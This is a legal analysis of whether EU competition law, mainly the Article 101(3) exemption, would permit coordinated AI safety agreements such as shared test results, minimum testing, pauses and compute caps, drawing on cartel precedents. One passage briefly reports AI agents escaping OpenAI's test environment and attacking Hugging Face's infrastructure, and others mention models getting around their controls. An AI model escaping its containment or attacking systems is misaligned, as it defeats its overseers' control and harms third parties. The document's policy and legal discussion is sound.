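# How the Article 101(3) TFEU exemption would apply to AI safety agreements

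## The exemption and the agreements it would be applied to

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's main rule on agreements between companies. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its third paragraph exempts those that meet four conditions. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the article together with the competition authorities and courts of the member states, usually against companies that fix prices or divide up customers. In 2026 lawyers and AI companies began to argue over whether competition law also hinders safety agreements, in which competing AI developers make commitments on how they test, secure, release or pace their models. The most relevant developers are frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models.

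### What Article 101 prohibits

*Prohibition of Restrictive Agreements and Exemptions* (Ellger, 2012) divides Article 101 into three parts: a comprehensive prohibition, the legal consequence of breaching it, and the exemption. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits "all agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and that restrict competition by their object or effect. An undertaking is any body that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form, so a lab with a charitable parent or a public mission in its charter is still an undertaking. In a concerted practice, rivals knowingly coordinate to avoid the risk of competing, but they need not promise one another anything, so an unsigned understanding between chief executives can fall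 within the article.

Article 101 does not apply to a company that acts alone. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", in a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces. (Pretraining is the first large-scale phase of building a model.) The article does not cover that decision, but it would have applied if Anthropic had first agreed with OpenAI that both would wait six weeks, even though Anthropic's model would have arrived no later than it now will.

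The second example on the Treaty's list, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", is more relevant here than the first, which is price-fixing. A joint pause in training limits technical development on almost any reading, and an agreed ceiling on computing power probably limits investment as well. The European Commission cites cartels that fix prices or share out markets as the most flagrant infringements. If an agreement is harmful enough by its nature, an authority can treat it as a restriction by object and need not prove its effects on the market.

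Article 101 can apply to an agreement between frontier labs even though most of them are American. In its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the prohibition covers foreign companies if they implement their agreement inside the common market. Labs that sell the same models in the EU and the US would implement a release delay in both. A waiver from the US government would therefore not change whether the agreement complies with Article 101.

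Article 101(2) makes a prohibited agreement "automatically void", so no court will enforce it. The Commission can also fine each party up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and anyone harmed by the agreement can sue for damages in a national court. Voidness is itself a problem for a pause, because each lab holds back on the understanding that the others will too. If the agreement is void, the labs that kept to it have no claim against one that secretly resumed training. Whether the exemption applies therefore also decides whether the labs can make a binding commitment to one another.

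### The four conditions

Paragraph 3 makes the prohibition inapplicable to an agreement that passes four tests:

1. It helps to improve how goods are made or distributed, or it promotes "technical or economic progress". The Commission calls a benefit of this sort an efficiency gain. Nothing in the wording mentions safety, and whether a lower chance of catastrophe qualifies is a matter of interpretation.
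2. It does so while "allowing consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit". "Consumers" is broader here than in ordinary speech. It takes in everyone who uses the product, directly or indirectly, including a business that buys access to a model in order to build its own software on it.
3. It does not impose "restrictions which are not indispensable to the attainment of these objectives". Labs that could reach the same level of safety separately, or with a shorter pause, would fail here.
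4. It does not put the parties in a position to eliminate competition for "a substantial part of the products in question".

An agreement must meet all four conditions, so even one with an enormous benefit fails if it removes competition from a substantial part of the market. This is difficult for AI safety agreements. A pause does little good if the second-best lab carries on training, so the pauses most likely to work are those that nearly every lab has joined, which also leave the least competition.

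The second and fourth conditions depend on the relevant market, meaning the products that customers regard as interchangeable and the area in which companies compete to sell them under similar conditions. Authorities measure an agreement's harm within that market and normally look for its benefits there too. Market boundaries for frontier AI are not obvious. Chat subscriptions for the public, paid access for software developers and agents that write code might be one market or three, and a pause in training also affects models that no one sells yet. This matters because most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt have never paid for a frontier model, so an assessment confined to the labs' customers would leave out much of the benefit that a safety agreement is meant to provide.

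Until 2004 a company that wanted the exemption had to notify its agreement to the Commission and wait, since only the Commission could grant it. Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since 1 May 2004, replaced that system with self-assessment, so companies now judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions. An agreement that meets them is lawful from the start without any official decision. A company that wrongly concludes its agreement qualifies may learn years later, from an authority or a claimant, that the agreement was unlawful all along.

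Under Article 2 of the same Regulation, whoever alleges an infringement must prove that the agreement restricts competition. The companies must then prove that they meet the conditions of the exemption, so doubt about the agreement's benefits counts against them. In an ordinary case, such as a joint venture that cuts the cost of a component, the companies can submit invoices and engineering studies. Labs that paused to avert a disaster would have to prove the value of preventing a disaster that never happened. It is quite possible that this rule would affect the outcome more than the wording of any single condition.

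### How the question became a practical one

Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause before the autumn of 2026. On 29 June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent one. In July about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* treats this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that more than a thousand people who work at AI labs also asked in July for a mechanism to pace development.

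On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. By pacing he means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training. He set out three steps. In the first, each lab gives a team of independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic committed itself to this alone. In the second, which raises the competition law issue, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some of what the second step requires is "legally challenging, and will require government support". He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver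 for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) covers both replies and is one of the few early reports to consider EU law. It points out that Europe has no waiver to grant because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The labs do not need a waiver if their agreement meets the four conditions, since the exemption then applies automatically. But they cannot get binding confirmation in advance that the agreement meets them. The closest substitute is an informal guidance letter from the Commission, which does not bind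 the courts.

Three days later, on 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, those discussions appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. The same day, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. By 7 October, Koenig (2026) was reporting in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

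Lehane's remark and the later request probably do not contradict each other, because talking about safety is different conduct from agreeing to develop more slowly. American lawyers make roughly the same distinction. Holland & Knight warn that a court could characterise a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The debate in the United States was still going on as of 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated slowing is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

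In Europe the first signals were political. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called in her annual State of the Union address for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). A day later Europe's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, while a senior American official said that enforcers had to hear more about possible safety collaborations before they could judge them, as Perlman (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Il Foglio criticised the idea in *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026). A lab should be wary of relying on von der Leyen's speech, because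 she endorsed a goal without saying that competitors may reach it by agreement among themselves, and a national court hearing a damages claim would owe the speech no deference.

Such claims already exist in the United States. On 21 September, Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reported a lawsuit over the public statements in which four AI companies backed a slowdown. The suit alleges that the statements were an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers. The case is in California, according to El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026), and American law governs it. The claimant will have to show that there was an agreement at all, which a handful of social media posts may not establish. But a European claimant would make the same argument about the second condition of Article 101(3). Customers pay for access to models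 that keep getting better, and a pact to improve them more slowly gives those customers less for their money.

The labs' most formal joint step so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company commits itself to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Each company could keep most of these promises alone. The exception is a sentence under which the signatories are to hold meetings and agree on "standards and best practices" for safety, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point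 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it. Article 101 can apply to competitors who meet regularly to set standards, even if a president has signed their agreement.

Amodei has since turned towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (the point at which AI systems develop their own successors without people). If an EU law required the labs to slow down and left them no choice, Article 101 would not apply to that conduct, because the article covers only what companies decide for themselves. Until such a law exists, any common pace has to come from an agreement that complies with Article 101.

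### Four sample agreements

"Safety cooperation" can mean anything from a shared bug report to an industry-wide halt, so a single verdict on the whole range would not be useful. El Financiero argues that shared research, threat warnings and test methods should be lawful with some care, and that the difficulty begins when an agreement limits inputs or results, through caps on computing power, moratoria or concerted delays. Huijts draws a similar distinction under EU law in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, suggesting that carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be possible, while coordination on pace could raise problems under Article 101, particularly if it restricts innovation or disadvantages new entrants. The four hypothetical agreements below span that range. In each, the parties are most of the frontier labs, which all sell their models in the EU.

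Under **Agreement A**, each lab tells the others what it found when it tested a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and reports incidents in which a model got around its controls. No lab promises to act on what it learns. A bill by the US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create an antitrust carve-out for much the same exchange. According to Asianet Newsable, it covers information on loss of control, on cyber and biological threats and on attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. US enforcers said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that this policy does not necessarily settle questions about pace, capabilities or release dates. Agreement A still carries some competition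 risk, because rivals could learn from a test result how capable an unreleased model is and perhaps roughly when to expect it.

**Agreement B** sets a common minimum of testing before release. No lab releases a model until it has run an agreed set of tests, and outside evaluators check that it has done so. Each lab remains free to test more, set its own prices and choose its release date once the tests are complete. Of the sample agreements, B is the one that Amodei's proposals and the White House accord most closely resemble. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his statement in the September essay that AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards". B goes further than the accord, which neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

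B also overlaps with the labs' existing duties. Constantin points out that since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out documented adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But Huijts finds that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. The labs could credit B only with the safety it adds to what the Act already requires.

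**Agreement C: a six-month pause in training.** The labs write down a dangerous capability in advance. If a test finds it in any of their models, they all stop training new frontier models for six months. The idea is based on *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, which proposes a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. The developers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

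C ends after six months, whereas that scheme ends when a safety threshold is met. A fixed period is easier to verify, but it may outlast the danger or run out before anyone has dealt with it, and either way the labs would have to justify its length to an authority. Alaga and Schuett also distinguish versions of their scheme by what makes developers pause: public pressure without a formal agreement, an agreement among themselves, or a legal requirement. C relies on an agreement among developers, so Article 101 applies to it in full.

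**Agreement D: a standing compute cap.** The labs agree not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The AI Act also uses this measure, and presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The cap needs no trigger and has no end date. It goes well beyond anything Amodei has asked for. He proposes limits on the rate of progress, and in the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". D is included among the samples because a compute cap is simple to state and comparatively easy to check, and because it restricts competition more bluntly than the other three agreements. It applies regardless of what a model can do or how carefully its developer has built it, so a lab that had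 found a way to train a much larger model safely would still have to stay under the cap.

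## Which safety agreements restrict competition

Labs need the exemption only if their agreement restricts competition under Article 101(1). Labs that agree to stop training will almost certainly have to consider the exemption's four conditions, but labs that only warn one another about a security flaw may not. Labs must also prove larger benefits for a more harmful agreement, because the benefits have to make up for the harm to customers.

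### Restriction by object and by effect

Authorities first consider whether an agreement restricts competition by object, which they judge from its terms, its aims and the market in which it operates. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), authorities must interpret this category strictly. They can rely on solid experience that agreements of the same type, such as price-fixing agreements, are harmful, or on the features of the particular agreement. The harm need not involve prices, because companies also compete on innovation and quality.

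If an agreement's object is not harmful enough in itself, the authority has to show that the agreement has an appreciable effect on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. To do this, it compares the market with what would have happened without the agreement (the counterfactual). This comparison could help the labs. For example, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own, so an agreement to wait equally long might not have harmed its customers. An authority that finds a restriction by object does not have to make this comparison.

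The Commission generally treats an agreement between competitors as too minor to restrict competition if together they hold no more than 10% of any affected market. That threshold does not apply to restrictions by object, so two small labs that agreed to limit their training could not rely on it.

Safety plays only a small role in deciding whether an agreement restricts competition. EU courts weigh an agreement's good and bad effects only later, under Article 101(3), where the companies bear the burden of proof. Companies can still cite pro-competitive effects to dispute that their agreement is a restriction by object, but they must show that the effects are real, specific to the agreement and significant. Labs could argue that shared tests help competition by letting customers compare models, but a lower chance of an engineered pandemic, though valuable, is not a pro-competitive effect.

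The Treaty's list includes limits on technical development, but these are not automatically restrictions by object. Two companies that start a joint research project may each drop a project of their own, which literally limits technical development. The Commission does not condemn joint research for that reason alone, since it often brings better products to market sooner. It takes a different view when competitors simply agree to produce or develop less.

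### Irish beef: an agreed cut in capacity

*Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), a European Court of Justice case usually called *BIDS*, concerned the Irish beef industry, which had too many slaughterhouses. A study for the Irish government and the industry recommended cutting the number of beef processors from 20 to between four and six. The ten largest processors then formed a society to remove about a quarter of the industry's capacity. The processors behind the plan supplied about 93% of the market.

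Under the plan, the companies that stayed in business would pay the others to leave. Those leaving would close their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete for two years. To fund the payments, each remaining company would pay a levy of €2 per animal up to its usual volume and €11 per animal above it.

The society argued that it wanted to make the industry more efficient, not to harm consumers. It also said that total output would not fall, because the remaining plants could meet demand, and that their owners would still set their own prices and volumes. The Court rejected these arguments and found that the plan restricted competition by object. Companies have to decide independently how to act on the market, and without the plan the processors could have raised their profits only by competing harder or by merging. The €11 levy also discouraged the remaining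 companies from growing, and the rules on closed plants made it more expensive for newcomers to enter.

The Court held in this judgment that an agreement can have a restrictive object even if the parties also pursue legitimate aims and never intended to restrict competition, and that the time limits on the restrictions did not change their classification. An agreement between labs to pause could therefore fall under Article 101(1) even if the labs were sincere about safety and stopped for only six months. Their aims and the length of the pause would be relevant, if at all, only under the Article 101(3) exemption.

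The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions, its term for the most serious kind. It had, however, exempted a few capacity cuts in earlier decades. The Irish courts still had to decide whether this agreement qualified for exemption, but the society withdrew its claim in 2011 before the High Court ruled, according to the Irish competition authority's summary of the case (CCPC, *Beef Industry Development Society investigation*, 2011).

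### Car Emissions: an agreed limit on technical development

The closest precedent for AI is probably a Commission decision of July 2021 against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. Their diesel cars removed nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use.

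According to the Commission's press release, which EACCNY's *Antitrust* reproduces, the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing on it by coordinating. Each could be more certain that the others would not offer a noticeably cleaner car. The Commission classified this as a restriction by object in the form of a limitation of technical development. It did not decide, and did not need to decide, whether the cars met the legal emission standards.

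The carmakers had claimed that their technical discussions were not relevant to competition. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* reports that the Commission disagreed, because carmakers advertise their environmental performance and internal documents showed that the companies thought customers cared about refills. Labs would find it even harder to make this argument about a pause, because they advertise the capabilities of each new model and customers often switch to get them.

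The fines came to €875,189,000. Volkswagen had to pay €502,362,000, after a 45% reduction for helping the investigation, and BMW €372,827,000. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development. A lab is unlikely to get the same discount now that this precedent exists.

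In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group says that it always built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. The Commission still fined the company. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that companies gain nothing by claiming they never implemented an agreement with an anti-competitive object. By the same logic, a lab that signed a pause agreement and secretly carried on training could still be liable for having signed.

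Like the carmakers' agreement, a pause removes competition on something customers value. The carmakers agreed to do less for the public than they could have, whereas labs would be agreeing to do more, but that difference matters less to whether the agreement restricts competition than to its benefits. The decision also means that labs should never agree on a maximum level of safety. The Commission took a similar line in April 2025, when it fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old vehicles, according to Bird & Bird's *EU*. EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel* reports that part of that cartel was an agreement not to compete in advertising how much of a car could be recycled. Labs would run much the same risk if they promised not to advertise a better safety record than their rivals'.

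The Commission's competition department objected to only some of what the carmakers had discussed. Its letter to them, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), lists eight forms of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The companies could jointly develop software for dosing AdBlue, standardise the tank's filler neck and set minimum quality requirements for parts. They could also plan a refill network, provided they shared demand data only in anonymised and aggregated form.

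The letter's reasons were that the carmakers remained free to exceed the common requirements or develop a different technology, and that the department saw no sign that the cooperation made exhaust cleaning less effective. The letter is useful guidance on what technical cooperation between close rivals can look like, but it is not a formal Commission decision, so labs should not treat it as a binding list of permitted conduct.

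### Shared results and minimum tests

**Agreement A**, under which labs share test results and incident reports, probably does not restrict competition if they limit what they share. A description of how a model escaped its controls helps another lab fix the same weakness and reveals little about the first lab's commercial plans. Sharing a full set of capability scores for an unreleased model is riskier. If the other labs learned that a competitor was six months behind, they could safely delay their own releases, even though nobody had promised to. The Commission had roughly this objection to the carmakers' exchange of information. The Court also held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough for unlawful coordination.

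The labs could reduce the risk by sending results to an independent body that passes on only what others need to protect their systems. They should also consider who receives the reports, because the European Commission warns that competitors outside an exchange may suffer a significant disadvantage. A small developer could be disadvantaged in this way if it never heard about a serious vulnerability.

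**Agreement B** sets a minimum of testing before release, much like the carmakers' minimum requirements for parts. Each lab can test more and advertise that it does, so B is unlikely to be a restriction by object. The Commission's soft safe harbour for sustainability standards supports the same conclusion. B could still restrict competition by effect if only a few organisations can carry out the tests and the largest labs book most of their time, because a new entrant might then wait months to release a safe model.

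B requires labs to run the tests but not to achieve any particular result. Adding a pass mark would probably make B more useful for safety, since without one a lab could run every test, find a serious danger and release the model anyway. But a pass mark would also let competitors jointly decide which models reach the market, and an authority would scrutinise that much more closely.

### Pauses and compute caps

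There is a strong case for treating **Agreement C**, the six-month pause, as a restriction by object. Labs would replace their own decisions about when to train with a common one that bound most of the market, so customers could not easily switch to a rival that kept improving its models. After *BIDS*, neither the safety motive nor the fixed period takes the agreement outside Article 101(1). No authority has yet ruled on an AI pause, but this gives the labs little protection, because the Commission maintains that it can find a restriction by object in a type of agreement it has not previously condemned.

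An authority might also suspect that the pause was profitable. During those six months, the labs would save the high cost of training and sell their existing models without worrying that a competitor would make them obsolete.

The labs' best reply is that the category is meant to be interpreted strictly and that authorities have no experience of pauses triggered by a dangerous capability. In the beef and diesel cases, the companies benefited directly from competing less. C has a different purpose, applies only after a test has found a danger, and leaves the labs free to compete on price, service and improvements to existing models. This argument has some force because the law requires an authority to consider an agreement's aims and context.

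But the remaining beef processors also kept control of their prices and output, and the Court was not persuaded. C is also harder to defend because one failed test stops every lab, including those whose models passed. It is hard to describe that as merely keeping a dangerous product off the market. A version that stopped only the lab with the dangerous model would be easier to defend, though it would do less about the risk that another lab develops the same capability a month later. C is more likely than not to be a restriction by object. Even if it isn't, it would probably restrict innovation by effect, unless the labs could show that they would all have paused anyway.

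Renaming a pause does not change whether it restricts competition. Holland & Knight note that an American court would see an agreement to slow development together very differently from an agreement to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable. The same would be true in Europe, but only if the labs really did set their own timetables. EU law allows ancillary restraints, which are restrictions objectively necessary for some other, harmless cooperation that would be impossible without them. A pause would not qualify as ancillary to joint safety research, because labs can do that research while they continue to train models.

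**Agreement D**, the standing compute cap, is even harder to defend, because it covers safe models too and never expires. In *BIDS* the Court objected to a levy that made it expensive for a company to grow beyond its usual volume. D would go further and ban labs outright from training above the limit.

A court would very likely find that D is a restriction by object. The labs could argue that computing power is only an input, and that they would still compete to build better models with the same amount of it and might put more effort into efficient algorithms as a result. This is partly true, but the size of an AdBlue tank is not what a driver ultimately wants either, and the Commission still found that coordinating tank sizes limited technical development. The competition department accepted the carmakers' joint focus on one cleaning technology because each could pursue others. Under D,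 a lab that believed larger models were the best way forward could not pursue them.

The labs might also try to rely on *Wouters*, a 2002 judgment about a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The Court held that the rule fell outside Article 101(1) because the proper practice of law required it. The Court has since limited this reasoning to agreements that do not restrict competition by object, so *Wouters* might help with B but probably not with C or D.

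### Government encouragement and legal compulsion

Legal compulsion can take conduct outside Article 101, but government encouragement cannot, even when the government wants companies to achieve a public goal through self-regulation. A task force set up by Ireland's agriculture minister supported the beef processors and had recommended their compensation fund. In *French Beef*, farmers and slaughterhouses agreed on minimum cattle prices during the mad cow crisis with the support of the French agriculture minister, but the EU's General Court upheld the finding of an infringement in 2006.

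Companies that can refuse a government's request, including the signatories of the White House accord, are still making their own decision when they agree to it. In *Wood Pulp*, the Court applied similar reasoning to some exporters that relied on a US law exempting export cartels from American antitrust rules. The Court replied that the law permitted such cartels but did not require them, so the companies could have complied with both legal systems by competing.

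Even if a single EU country required labs to pause, EU competition rules might still apply. Italian law once required match manufacturers to join a consortium that divided production among them. In its 2003 *CIF* judgment, the Court held that a national competition authority must disregard such a law if it conflicts with EU competition rules, although the authority cannot penalise companies for what the law previously forced them to do. Labs that wanted a lasting mandatory pause would be safer with EU legislation.

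The Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines list official support for an agreement as a reason to reduce the penalty, but that support does not make the agreement lawful.

Labs can also lobby together for legislation. One of the eight forms of cooperation in the European Commission's letter to the carmakers was a common position on future emissions legislation, as long as the companies did not use it to coordinate their conduct on the market. Labs could therefore campaign jointly for mandatory limits on the speed of AI development, but they would need the exemption to agree to observe those limits before the law was passed.

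### Whether a restriction by object can be exempted

A restriction by object can still be exempted under Article 101(3). In *Matra Hachette* (1994), a French car manufacturer challenged the Commission's decision to exempt a joint venture in which Ford and Volkswagen would develop and build a people carrier. The court upheld the exemption and stated that, in principle, any anti-competitive practice can qualify if it meets all four conditions. The Court of Justice applied the same principle to restrictions by object in *Superleague* (2023), a dispute over football authorities' power to approve new competitions, and required convincing arguments and evidence on each condition.

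American courts treat some restrictions as illegal per se and hear no justification for them. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would save a pacing agreement that an American court put in that category. In Europe, the labs could still try to prove that the agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3).

The Commission thinks companies will rarely obtain an exemption for severe restrictions of competition. Its 2004 guidelines on the exemption explain that such restrictions usually create no objective benefit and leave consumers worse off. A price cartel, for example, moves money from customers to sellers. Companies can also usually achieve any genuine benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

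These reasons do not all apply equally to a safety agreement. A pause, if it works, lowers the risk of catastrophe for everyone rather than raising the labs' profits. That makes C and D more promising candidates for exemption than an ordinary cartel. But the labs' customers would still wait longer for better models, and a court would ask why a narrower agreement could not have made those models safe.

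## Whether reduced catastrophic risk counts as an efficiency gain

The first condition of Article 101(3) requires an agreement to help improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The main benefit of a coordinated pause is a lower chance of catastrophe, which does not fit easily into any of these categories. If it does not fit at all, Agreements C and D fail the first condition, however much they would reduce the risk.

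### Objective advantages

The basic reading of the condition dates from the European Court of Justice's *Grundig v Consten* (1966). Grundig, a German maker of radios and televisions, had made Consten its only distributor in France and kept other dealers from importing its products there. The companies said Consten needed this protection to order stock in advance and to offer guarantees and repairs. The Court answered that an improvement must bring "appreciable objective advantages" that make up for the harm to competition. Not everything the parties gain from their agreement counts as an improvement, because by that measure every clause would look indispensable. The companies also argued, in effect, that Consten would have refused the deal without protection, but the Court thought this had nothing to do with better distribution.

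A lab might likewise say that it would not have paused unless its rivals did. That may well be true, and it matters under the third condition, but it doesn't show that the pause improved anything.

The Court repeated the test in 2009 in *GlaxoSmithKline*, a case about a drug company's sales conditions for wholesalers. It also accepted that the advantages may lie in the future if they are sufficiently likely, according to the passages reproduced in Chillin'Competition's *Tougher Article 81(1) EC, Laxer Article 81(3) EC?* (2009). In the post, Nicolas Petit considered the Commission's version of the four conditions almost impossible to meet in practice and read the judgment as a modest relaxation. The Court used much the same formula in *Superleague* in 2023.

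### Cost savings and better products

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004) give the fullest account of what counts as an advantage. They use the Treaty's old numbering, in which Article 101 was Article 81. The exemption mentions only goods, but the Commission applies it to services by analogy, so the wording does not exclude access to a model. The Guidelines divide efficiency gains into cost savings and quality improvements, but do not treat the distinction as strict.

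Companies often save money by sharing resources. Running a truck costs about the same whether it is full or nearly empty, so two companies that combine their deliveries spend less on each item. Labs under Agreement B could similarly pay for one set of testing tools instead of several, and a report under Agreement A could spare a lab an investigation that a rival had already finished. These savings would count as efficiency gains, but they have little to do with reducing catastrophic risk and are probably small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

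Quality improvements are more promising. The Commission imagines two companies that jointly develop a tyre made of separate cells, so that a puncture in one doesn't collapse the whole tyre. The driver is safer and no longer needs to carry a spare, and the Commission counts both as objective benefits. Safety can therefore be an efficiency gain, at least when it is a feature of the product.

Companies have to explain what the benefit is, how the agreement produces it, how large and how likely it is, and when it will arrive. The European Commission disregards cost savings that companies make simply by agreeing to produce less, because these savings come from market power and create nothing of value. The labs therefore could not count the money they saved on training during a pause.

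The link between the agreement and the benefit must also normally be direct. The Commission's example of an indirect link is an agreement that raises profits, which the companies say they will invest in research. Labs could expect a similar objection if they promised to spend the proceeds of a pause on safety work. The rule is not absolute. Glaxo argued that higher revenue would pay for more research, and the EU courts held that the Commission had not properly examined that argument.

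Labs should also avoid arguing that a pause protects careful developers from careless ones. In the Commission's view, companies cannot justify a restriction on the ground that it keeps competition fair, because ensuring fair competition is a job for legislators.

### The argument for counting a lower risk

The case for a safety agreement under the first condition has four premises:

1. Without the agreement, frontier models would create some risk of catastrophic harm.
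2. The agreement lowers that risk, and does so directly enough.
3. A lower risk of this harm is an objective advantage of the kind the condition covers.
4. The advantage is appreciable and makes up for the loss of competition.

Premises 1 and 4 depend mostly on evidence about how likely a catastrophe is and what customers lose by waiting. The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports premise 1, but the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Premise 2 depends on how the labs draft their agreement. Premise 3 is the main legal problem, and whether it holds depends on the advantage the labs claim. They could claim that customers get a safer product, that customers avoid harm, or that society as a whole avoids harm.

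### A safer model as a better product

The tyre example makes premise 3 fairly easy to support if the agreement leads to safer models. Customers also seem to care about safety, which helps. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, describe responsible development as an essential way AI companies compete, and note that a company can suffer serious commercial harm if it falls short of what people expect.

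A tyre protects the driver who bought it, but only some AI safety features protect the customer. An agent that stays within its permissions protects the company that deployed it. But when a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, it protects strangers and makes the product slightly worse for the few customers who ask, many of them presumably scientists with honest reasons. The gravest misuse risks mostly threaten people other than the customer, so the argument that safety makes a better product, though the easiest to make legally, leaves out most of the catastrophic risk.

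**Agreement A** can rely on this argument. A lab that reads how a rival's model evaded its controls can fix the same weakness in its own. The agreement does not require labs to act on what they learn, so any improvement depends on their choosing to do so. This probably does not defeat the argument, because the European Commission accepts that a technology licence is directly linked to the better products it makes possible, even though the licensee still has to make them.

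**Agreement B** can use it less easily, because tests find faults without fixing them and B sets no pass mark. Still, a lab is more likely to fix a serious fault once outside evaluators know whether it has run the agreed tests. If the labs also published comparable results, they could claim a separate benefit, because the European Commission's 2023 guidelines recognise that agreements can produce efficiency gains by helping consumers compare products.

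**Agreement C**, as it stands, does not give customers a safer product. The next models may be better if the labs spend the six months building safeguards, but if they only wait, customers get the same model half a year later. In another of the Commission's examples, an agreement between two tyre manufacturers brings a much safer tyre to market three years early, whereas C would delay the next models. The labs could improve their case by adding a duty to analyse the dangerous capability and develop precautions, as Alaga and Schuett propose in their scheme for coordinated pausing.

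This argument doesn't really work for Agreement D. A model trained under the compute cap may be less dangerous because it is less capable, but a customer who wanted a more capable one has not received a better product.

### Harm that customers avoid

People who buy AI models can also be harmed by them. A hospital that pays for a model to summarise patient records could lose its systems to a cyberattack that someone else carried out with the same model. Preventing that attack benefits the hospital even if the product it bought doesn't improve. The parties to all four sample agreements can therefore make this argument.

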